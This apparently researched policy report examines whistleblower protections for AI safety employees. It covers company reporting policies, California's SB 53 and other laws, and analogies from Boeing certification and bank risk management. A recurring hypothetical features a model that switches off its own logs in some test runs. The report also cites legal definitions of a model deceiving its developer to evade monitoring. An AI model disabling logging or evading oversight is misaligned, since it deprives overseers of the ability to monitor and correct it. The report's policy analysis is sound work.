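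Some of the scores went out of date within weeks. Anthropic got 0 on making its policy accessible, but published part of it the next month. OpenAI got 0 on acknowledging reports within seven days and on giving feedback within three months, but its 2026 policy has shorter deadlines for both in misconduct cases. The scores also depended partly on the companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic, which had no public policy at the time, described its protections in a survey.

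*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different ranking. It assessed the frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they manage severe risks, and one of its 65 criteria was "speak-up culture". Anthropic scored 90% on it, xAI 75% and OpenAI 25%.

These results differ because the reviewers looked at different documents. In its framework, xAI promises to protect employees who report breaches of it, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI scored low because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but leaves the promise not to retaliate to the policy itself. Anthropic's score is for a framework it has since replaced. For an employee choosing between employers, the detailed policies are probably a better guide than a sentence in a safety framework.

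AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and discussed its criticisms with the company's leaders. It later found in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. One recommendation concerned the role of OpenAI's lawyers. Transformer had pointed out that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. The compliance team now runs the process, but AIWI says OpenAI hasn't shown how independent it is from lawyers, human resources and executives. AIWI also warns that OpenAI's promises may not be legally binding where no law backs them up.

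The latest broad rating of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The best of nine companies got a B for governance and accountability, and four got an F. Each grade combines four indicators, so it is weak evidence about any one company's reporting channel.

### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to get AI companies to publish their reporting policies. AIWI also asked for usage data, such as the number of reports, the outcome of each, how many people complained of retaliation and what share of reporters later left. It was watching six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral.

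OpenAI published a policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and a longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. The other four companies had not published full policies when AIWI last reported on them, in December for Mistral and late January for the rest. None of the six was regularly publishing usage data. Anthropic had informally shared some information about use of its channel in a review with METR and has promised to monitor the system.

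It is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when the criticisms arrived. AIWI describes Anthropic as the first company to publish its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, but by then California had passed a law requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that both companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. It also reports that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

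Data on the use of reporting channels would help most in detecting retaliation through poor ratings, because a single case is weak evidence. Suppose 20% of a company's staff get a lower rating than the year before. If one employee's rating falls after she raises a concern, this could easily be chance. If 50 people raise concerns, about 10 would normally get lower ratings. If 20 do, managers are probably marking people down for raising concerns, unless those who report differ from their colleagues in some other way. A company already has the information to make this comparison, but it would have to leave out anonymous reports.

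### Do internal channels work?

The largest study of internal reporting comes from outside the AI industry. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were lower, according to AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*.

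One explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it leads to a lawsuit. But well-run companies may also get more reports because staff trust them, and face fewer lawsuits because they are well run. The hotline itself might then do little to reduce lawsuits. The finding is still evidence against the idea that a company with many reports must be in trouble.

Few reports can be a bad sign, because people also stop reporting when they are afraid or don't know how. If a company receives 40 reports one year and 10 the next, it may have fixed its problems, or its staff may have seen a colleague punished for reporting. AIWI's interviews with AI insiders suggest that many are unfamiliar with their company's reporting system. One former insider said that managers would automatically find out if someone took the training on how to report.

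A company with a quiet hotline could check whether staff are holding back concerns by looking at faults that came to light in other ways. If outside testers find 12 serious faults and staff had already reported nine of them, people are speaking up. If staff had reported only one, the company has a problem. The company would also have to count warnings given in meetings, because OpenAI, at least, prefers staff to raise safety concerns there.

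Stubben and Welch's findings apply only loosely to AI safety. Ordinary hotlines mostly handle matters such as harassment and theft, where an investigator can often establish what happened. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a company controls its AI models, because a dangerous release may be legal and harm nobody for years.

Internal reporting can be risky. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. This makes internal reporting look riskier than it is, because most people report internally first anyway. Suppose that 80 of 100 people report internally first and 20 go straight to the regulator. If 20 of the 100 suffer retaliation, and 19 of those 20 reported internally first, the risk is about 24% for people who reported internally first and 5% for the others, which is still a large difference.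 One likely reason for the difference is that an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

The National Whistleblower Center generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. That may be good advice for someone who has found a fraud, but it suits the evaluation lead less well. A regulator may have no power to stop a legal launch, and probably couldn't do so within six days. Everyone who can delay the launch works for the company or sits on its board.

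### Outside assessors inside the company

An employee might be safer if somebody else inside the company could raise the same concern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposed that AI companies host independent assessors with access to systems, documents and staff similar to an employee's. The assessors would work there continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and follow an agreed procedure for escalating serious findings.

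Assessors would first report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the company's response. They would take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases they could go to a government body, although Charnock and colleagues accept that this may be hard to arrange while companies host assessors voluntarily. The paper's immediate recommendations cover escalation only as far as the board.

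Two early trials had much looser arrangements. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own AI agents. Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours of learning about it, but METR's public report describes no procedure for handling a refusal. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack for two days and spent six, but they still couldn't query the model involved.

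An assessor doesn't depend on the company for her performance rating or shares, so she can repeat an employee's concern with much less risk to herself. She can also collect her own evidence. If she finds the missing logs, the company no longer has to decide whether to believe the evaluation lead, and the evaluation lead doesn't have to be the one who delayed the launch. She could also sit in on meetings to see whether managers follow the written policy when they handle warnings.

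Charnock and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example of the senior employee who would receive the assessors' findings first. He already receives staff reports about breaches of the safety policy, so if he dismissed an employee's concern, he might also dismiss it when the assessors raised it. Much of the benefit for Anthropic's staff would therefore come from the assessors' right to take their findings to people above him.

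Staff may also be wary of the assessors. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees could censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the assessors can't see. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might reasonably want written permission before talking to an assessor.

The assessors have careers to protect too, and may soften their findings if their organisation wants more work from the company or if they hope to be hired by it. Charnock and colleagues suggest ruling out payments that depend on the findings and requiring a waiting period before assessors can join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. They also want assessors to be able to report serious risks to the authorities without punishment from the AI company or their own employer.

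## Whom do whistleblower laws protect, and for what?

If a company punishes a safety employee for reporting a concern, she has to rely on the law. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. But many dangers from AI models don't involve breaking a law, so someone may have no protection for warning about one, however serious it is.

Existing law protects the evaluation lead if she reports that her company lied to investors about a test. But it isn't illegal for a model to switch off its logs in 3 of 200 runs, and launching that model may be legal too. Before 2026, California's general whistleblower law would not have covered a report about the logs. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them.

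Legislators can protect people who warn about dangers as well as those who report crimes. They can also make safety practices legal duties, so that neglecting them breaks the law. California has done both.

### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its whistleblower section (reproduced by FindLaw) forbids them to punish a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers or breaches of the law. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model.

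The evaluation lead would almost certainly qualify for protection under SB 53, but an engineer on the product team who noticed the missing logs might not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, though a court may have to decide. The law's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing, or outside evaluators.

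The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

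The evaluation lead could argue that a model that switches off its logs might evade control. She wouldn't have to prove it, because the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. But she would have to connect three odd runs to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and LawAI worries that this will discourage people from reporting. The single-incident rule also excludes some large dangers. If a fault seemed likely to injure ten people in each of 20 accidents, the total would be 200, but no single accident would pass the threshold.

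An employee may find it easier to report a breach of a legal duty. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow their own published safety framework and must not mislead the public about it. If the framework promises a test and the company skips it, any employee can report this as lawbreaking without estimating casualties. However, each company writes its own framework, and if the wording is vague, few actions would clearly breach it.

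Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The missing logs might therefore count as an incident if the evaluation lead's programming task was an ordinary test, but not if it was meant to tempt the model into switching off the logs. If they do count, she could report the company for failing to disclose the incident.

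SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with the power to investigate it, but not those who go to the press. LawAI notes that "federal authority" might not include members of Congress, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

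SB 53 also protects employees for reporting concerns, but not for acting on them in other ways. If the evaluation lead refuses to sign the safety report, she has to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who refuse to take part in lawbreaking. Because a risky launch is often legal, she may have more protection for telling the attorney general about it than for trying to delay it.

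### Anonymous reports and the board

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

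This won't help much with a launch six days away, because the directors might not see the report for three months. It should help more with slow problems, because a manager who rejects ten warnings in a quarter can't easily keep them from the board.

LawAI points out a gap in these rules. An employee can use the anonymous process if she is acting in good faith, but the ban on retaliation only applies if she had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger. An employee who sincerely reports a vague suspicion may therefore have no claim if her manager works out who she is and punishes her. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

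### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. In early September 2025, shortly before the final votes, amendments narrowed this to covered employees and limited which dangers they could report. Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that many well-known AI whistleblowers would not have qualified under the final version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told him that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball". Her group had supported an early draft.

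Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the bill was still novel because it protected reports about safety practices that may be legal.

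The argument about trade secrets seems fairly weak. SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to the authorities, so covering more employees would not have allowed anyone to publish a secret. Gandhi's concern about unfair reports is stronger, since each one takes up a company's time and adds to its legal fees.

Some of the criticism also goes too far. The section protects any covered employee who reasonably believes that a catastrophic danger exists, whether or not it has hurt anybody. Yet Winshell writes that, apart from a predicted catastrophe, the law protects staff only after harm has happened, and a table in his article lists warnings before harm as unprotected. Most of the critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but the section uses them mainly to determine which employees it covers. The more serious problem is that a covered employee who foresees an accident that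 would kill five people has no protection under SB 53 unless the company is also breaking the law.

It is unclear who asked for the changes. Wiener's office said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but would not say who had proposed individual edits, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

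### Connecticut, Illinois and New York

Other states have since borrowed California's wording, with differences that matter to staff.

| Law | In force | Who can report a danger that breaks no law | How serious the danger must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Employees responsible for safety incidents | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Connecticut, 2026 act | October 2026 | The same group | The same, but only for weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes |
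| Illinois, AI safety act | January 2027 | The same group | As in California |
| New York, general labour law | Already in force | Employees and contractors | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety |

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) gives large developers until January 1, 2027 to set up an anonymous internal process and requires them to provide "reasonable" updates rather than monthly ones. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk omits a model evading its developer's control. The evaluation lead, who worries that the model is escaping supervision, would therefore lose her best argument.

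Connecticut's ban on retaliation is also oddly worded. Read literally, it forbids developers from having a rule, policy or contract that lets managers punish someone for reporting a catastrophic danger, so a manager who punished someone without such a provision might not violate the ban. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's rules on covered employees, anonymous reports and quarterly reports to directors. It omits California's rule on the burden of proof and gives employees no right to sue under the act. But it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of breaches, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Since 2025, the general act has covered reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it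 lets employees sue. Safety employees in Illinois may therefore be better protected by the general act than by the AI act.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns, but the final version, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates it to an earlier stage of the bill.

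Staff in New York can still use the state's general labour law, which may serve them nearly as well. LawAI notes that the law covers serious danger to even one person, so the evaluation lead would not have to predict a catastrophe. She would usually have to try to tell her employer before going to a public body.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover many dangers that break no law, and it does not have California's threshold of 50 casualties.

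Under the bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay. Someone with a $400,000 salary who was out of work for a year could receive $800,000, although it is unclear whether the bill would cover lost shares. Employees would have six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

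The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The request failed, and the bill was still pending in early November. In an overview published later that month, Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote that none of the federal proposals for mandatory AI safety rules had become law.

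Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The terms of that protection are not public. The draft would also override some state AI laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but it is unclear whether it would override state whistleblower rules.

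A similar House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of one of its backers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If a federal law removed the duty to follow a published safety framework, for example, staff could no longer report a skipped test as a breach of state law. They would depend on whatever the federal law put in its place.

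### How Europe and Britain deal with legal dangers

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks to the public and report serious incidents. An employee who thinks her company has ignored such a risk can therefore often report it as a breach of the law, while an American colleague could report it only as a danger.

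The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without technically breaking them, so it suits warnings given before a launch. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them report straight to an authority. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

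For general-purpose models, that authority is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In November 2025 it opened an online tool for people who work for or with the developers of these models. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An employee in San Francisco could also send a report, but European employment law would do little to protect her if her American employer dismissed her.

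Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 can protect workers who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. A worker can make a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems, such as a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. She can be protected if she tells her employer or a regulator on an official list, but has to meet much stricter conditions to be protected if she goes to the press. Britain has no single AI regulator, so she might struggle to find an official body with the expertise to judge a report about AI.

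Section 43J of the same act voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure, though the rest of the agreement can stand. Google DeepMind's lifetime clause therefore could not stop a former researcher from making a protected disclosure about a dangerous model, but section 43J would not help a researcher who only wanted to criticize the company's strategy.

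### How much is the protection worth?

An employee can have a legal right to protection and still be very unlikely to win a case. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed American companies who report fraud, and its rules of proof resemble SB 53's. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examines claims from the Act's first three years. Employees won only 3.6% of cases decided by Labor Department investigators and 6.5% of appeals decided by the department's judges.

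These figures are old, and we can learn little from them about claims that companies settled, which may have been some of the stronger ones. Some of the losing claims were probably weak, but Moberly found that officials often rejected claims because the law didn't cover the employee or the report, without considering why the company had punished her. Terms such as "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" could easily cause the same problem under SB 53.

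A right with such low odds of success does little for the safety lead with $2 million in unvested shares, who stood to lose $100,000 on average by speaking up and to gain $24,000. If she had a 5% chance of winning in court, and winning would restore everything she lost, the law would cut her expected loss to $95,000. She would need a 76% chance of winning to break even by speaking up.

The law could help her more by making the company less likely to dismiss her. If fear of a lawsuit cut that risk from 5% to 1%, speaking up would be worthwhile even if she never went to court. California's fine for retaliation is too small to have this effect, since LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a greater threat because it can lead to damages, legal fees and the disclosure of managers' messages.

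Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers reported more dangers when unemployment benefits rose. This is better evidence for quick, reliable support than for a right to sue, because a worker can usually claim those benefits within weeks, without proving that her employer retaliated. A whistleblower who sues may wait years for a court's decision and get nothing.

### A poor rating nine months after a warning

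Suppose the evaluation lead reports the missing logs to her manager in March, after two years of top ratings. In December he gives her a middling rating, which costs her a $60,000 share grant, and writes that she needs to work better with the product team. She sues under SB 53.

She must first show that the law protected her report, meaning that she was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger. She must also show that the rating did her real harm, which in California courts generally means a material effect on her pay or working conditions. The lost grant would probably be enough, but a critical comment alone might not be.

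Next she must prove by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the rating. It needn't be the main reason. An angry message from her manager would help a great deal. So would evidence that he gave better ratings to colleagues who had annoyed the product team without raising a safety concern. If her only evidence is the timing, the nine-month gap counts against her, because many other things could have changed his opinion between March and December.

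If she gets this far, the company must prove that she would have received the same rating for legitimate, independent reasons. It needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard. Complaints about her from the previous January would help the company because they came before the report. If the product team complained only because her report had delayed its launch, the company would find it much harder to show that the complaints were an independent reason for the rating.

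California's general whistleblower law uses the same test, and in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) the state's Supreme Court confirmed that employees don't have to meet a stricter one. Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said PPG dismissed him for reporting that his manager had told him to mis-tint slow-selling paint. PPG pointed to his missed sales targets and falling ratings. A safety lead has no sales targets, so both she and her company would have fewer figures to support their accounts of her performance.

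A dismissal is easier to contest than a rating because it has a clear date, it obviously harms the employee, and several people have usually discussed it in writing. A rating may be one manager's sincere opinion. The evaluation lead has to show that her report influenced her manager, who may not realise that it did, but she doesn't have to prove that he meant to punish her.

While a case continues, a court can also do more about a dismissal than about a poor rating. Under SB 53, a judge can order a company to take an employee back temporarily, and must consider whether her treatment is frightening her colleagues into silence. After a poor rating, a judge has less to undo quickly, and the employee still has to work for the manager she is suing.

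She would also struggle to find a lawyer. With a 10% chance of winning, a claim for the $60,000 grant is worth $6,000 on average, while a claim for $1 million in shares lost through a dismissal is worth $100,000. The court can order the company to pay her lawyer, but only if she wins. A lawyer who relied on such an order to cover $150,000 of work would get back $15,000 on average.

The European directive would spare her the hardest step. It lists a negative performance assessment as a form of retaliation. Once she has shown that she made a protected report and then received a poor rating, the employer must prove that it had proper grounds for the rating.

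In Britain, a whistleblower faces an easier legal test when she challenges a poor performance rating than when she challenges a dismissal. The employer has to show why it gave the rating, and she wins if her disclosure had more than a trivial influence on it. A claim that the company dismissed her for whistleblowing succeeds only if the disclosure was the main reason.

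## How do other high-risk industries protect safety staff from the managers they check?

A court can examine a poor rating only after a manager has given it. Some high-risk industries try to prevent the problem by taking some control over safety staff's pay, ratings or budgets away from the managers they check. Aviation, banking, spaceflight and nuclear power have each done this differently, mostly after a failure that someone inside the organization had worried about.

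### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets large manufacturers do some of its checking. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In this role they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently, but Boeing still pays them. An inspector who refuses to certify an aircraft may therefore delay a delivery that her own employer has promised to an airline.

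This system is decades old, but Congress strengthened its protections in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. A House committee that investigated the crashes found an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certification staff who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA (2020) proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, alleging that staff in two certification units had reported to managers outside the approved structure, and that other managers had put pressure on certification staff at a plant in South Carolina. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), Boeing allegedly declined to interview a certification unit manager for a promotion after the manager filed a report of undue pressure, although the FAA considered the manager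 highly qualified. The FAA also found that the certification staff had done their duty despite the pressure, but an inspector who gave in would have had good reason not to tell the FAA.

In 2021 Boeing moved the administration of its certification unit away from the design engineers and business divisions. A year later it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser for certification staff with concerns about their work. The 2020 law also ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety management. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

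The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in salaries and furlough ranking, which affects who has to take unpaid leave when work is short. Some certification engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in Boeing's yearly audit of her certification work, so he could help judge whether she had been right to block one of his projects.

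Some staff described milder penalties, such as reassignments they hadn't requested. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that after bringing up safety concerns, some did not get a raise they had expected. Boeing says it strictly prohibits retaliation.

These are employees' own accounts, and an employee who misses a raise can rarely be sure why. Data from Boeing could have helped settle the matter, but the company supplied none when the panel asked for measures of how well its changes were working. The panel inferred that Boeing was not tracking such measures.

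Boeing's engineering union alleged that managers had retaliated against two engineers who, acting for the FAA, insisted that Boeing redo earlier work on the 777 and 787 to take account of new FAA advice (SPEEA, 2024). One of them quit over his treatment. Boeing said it had investigated and found no retaliation.

### How much of a Boeing bonus depended on safety?

Boeing also changed how it pays its executives. From 2019, the board's pay committee had to consult the safety committee when it assessed executives. From 2020, the company could take back bonuses from executives who broke safety rules or negligently supervised someone who did.

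Product safety had a small effect on executives' annual bonuses. In 2022 a group of operational measures counted for 15% of Boeing's performance score, and product safety made up a third of that. Executives received 116% of their target bonus, and product safety contributed 5 of those 116 percentage points, or about 4%. An executive with a $1 million bonus would have earned about $43,000 of it through product safety. To earn that year's long-term award, executives also had to complete a course on Boeing's safety management system, but completing it was little evidence of how they treated an inspector who stopped a delivery.

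In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing then raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) describes a single company-wide bonus structure from 2025, and notes that 93% of the chief executive's target pay that year was variable. Boeing says the changes were meant to reinforce a culture of "unity and accountability". A shared bonus may stop divisions from working against each other, but if certification staff are in the same scheme, they also lose money when they delay a delivery.

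### Boeing gets its powers back

Meanwhile, the FAA had tried to protect certification staff directly, with a September 2022 policy against interference by their employers (FAA, *Certification Reform Efforts*). The FAA (2025) later proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of these, at least two years after the reorganisation, a Boeing employee from outside the certification unit pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA did find out about this case, so the protections may have made such pressure easier to detect without making it rare.

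The FAA took back the job of issuing final certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft from Boeing in 2019, and for new 787s in 2022. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's certification authority for three years. From September 2025, Boeing issued some of these certificates in alternate weeks with the FAA, which found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing has issued all of them again since July 20, 2026.

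The alternating weeks were a sensible test of whether Boeing's inspectors apply the same standard as the FAA's. They are weaker evidence that Boeing's inspectors are independent of their managers, because the managers knew the FAA was comparing the results. A manager would have been foolish to pressure an inspector during those months, and may feel freer to do so now.

FAA managers could also weaken the protection, because an inspector who stands up to her employer needs the regulator to back her. FAA staff told the panel of cases in which FAA management had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled the certification staff and the FAA's oversight team without consulting them.

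### Paying bank risk managers separately

Banks have similar staff in risk management, compliance and other areas that regulators call control functions. In 2004 the British bank HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, and the next year Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank it was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. HBOS denied dismissing him for this, and a review by its auditor had supported the bank.

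After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of the largest economies, issued principles on bankers' pay. One principle is that risk and compliance staff should have enough authority and that their pay should not depend on the business areas they oversee. European Union law also requires banks to judge these staff by the objectives of their own function, and requires a board committee to directly oversee the pay of the most senior ones. American regulators issued similar guidance in 2010.

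Suppose a compliance officer's bonus is 0.1% of a trading desk's profit. If she blocks a deal that would have earned the desk $10 million, she loses $10,000. Under the newer rules, her bonus might depend instead on whether she reviewed deals on time and caught the breaches that auditors later found, so blocking the deal would not directly reduce it. Her bonus could still shrink if the bank earns less overall and cuts everyone's bonus.

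The second part of the reform applies to the people who take the risks. European banks must hold back at least 40% of a senior banker's bonus for several years, and at least 60% if the bonus is very large. If the banker's deals go wrong in the meantime, the bank can cancel the unpaid part, and sometimes recover money it has already paid. A trader with 60% of a $1 million bonus deferred could lose up to $600,000 if this year's trades go wrong, so he has more reason to listen when a risk manager objects.

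If banks defer risk managers' pay as well, this can discourage those managers from raising concerns, because the bank still holds several years of their pay when they decide whether to speak up. Unvested shares at an AI company have the same drawback.

Regulators have since relaxed some of these rules. Britain abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023, and in 2025 it cut the longest deferral period, for the most senior bankers, from eight years to four. In 2010, the US Congress ordered regulators to write a binding rule on incentive pay at financial companies, and they had not completed it fifteen years later.

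### Are banks with powerful risk managers safer?

The best-known evidence on the standing of risk managers comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the final version of which appeared in 2013. They studied 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the industry's assets, and scored each one for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts about the bank:

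- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They compared this score with how the bank's shares performed on the worst 5% of trading days in the following year, about 12 days out of 250. On those days the average bank's shares fell by 4.7%. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, the fall was 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method, which would make it about 4.4% or 4.1%. Banks that had scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008 and earned higher profits.

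A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and respect its risk managers, in which case the score would reflect the bank's caution without causing its safety. One of Ellul and Yerramilli's own findings supports this. The banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. If banks simply fitted their controls to their risks, these banks should have improved the most.

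Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a culture that never changes. The link with the score remained. But a bank may respond to a scare by selling its riskiest assets and promoting its risk chief in the same year. They therefore predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, reasoning that one bank's scare shouldn't affect other banks' choices. The link still held. This method assumes that banks of similar size had nothing else in common that affected their later risk, which is hard to be sure of because a 1999 law let banks expand into new businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that it is very difficult to tell whether strong risk management reduces risk or banks choose the two together.

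The study is weaker evidence about pay than about standing. The risk chief was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the observations, and banks don't have to publish the pay of anyone below that. For most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just under the fifth-highest salary. They also left out shares and options. When they compared each bank with itself over time, using the pay ratio in place of the whole score, they found no significant link with risk. Above all, the ratio measures how much the risk chief earned, not what the pay depended on. A bank that tied its risk chief's high pay to trading profits would have scored well, although the post-crisis rules aim to prevent such arrangements.

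After the crisis, American law required banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. A later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, used this change as a natural experiment, which gave it a better way to identify cause, and found that neither requirement affected risk. Some banks may have treated the new posts as a nuisance and given them no real power. Banks that trust their controls may also feel able to take more risk. The two studies' findings are compatible if risk managers help only where a bank's leaders want them to, which a law can't ensure.

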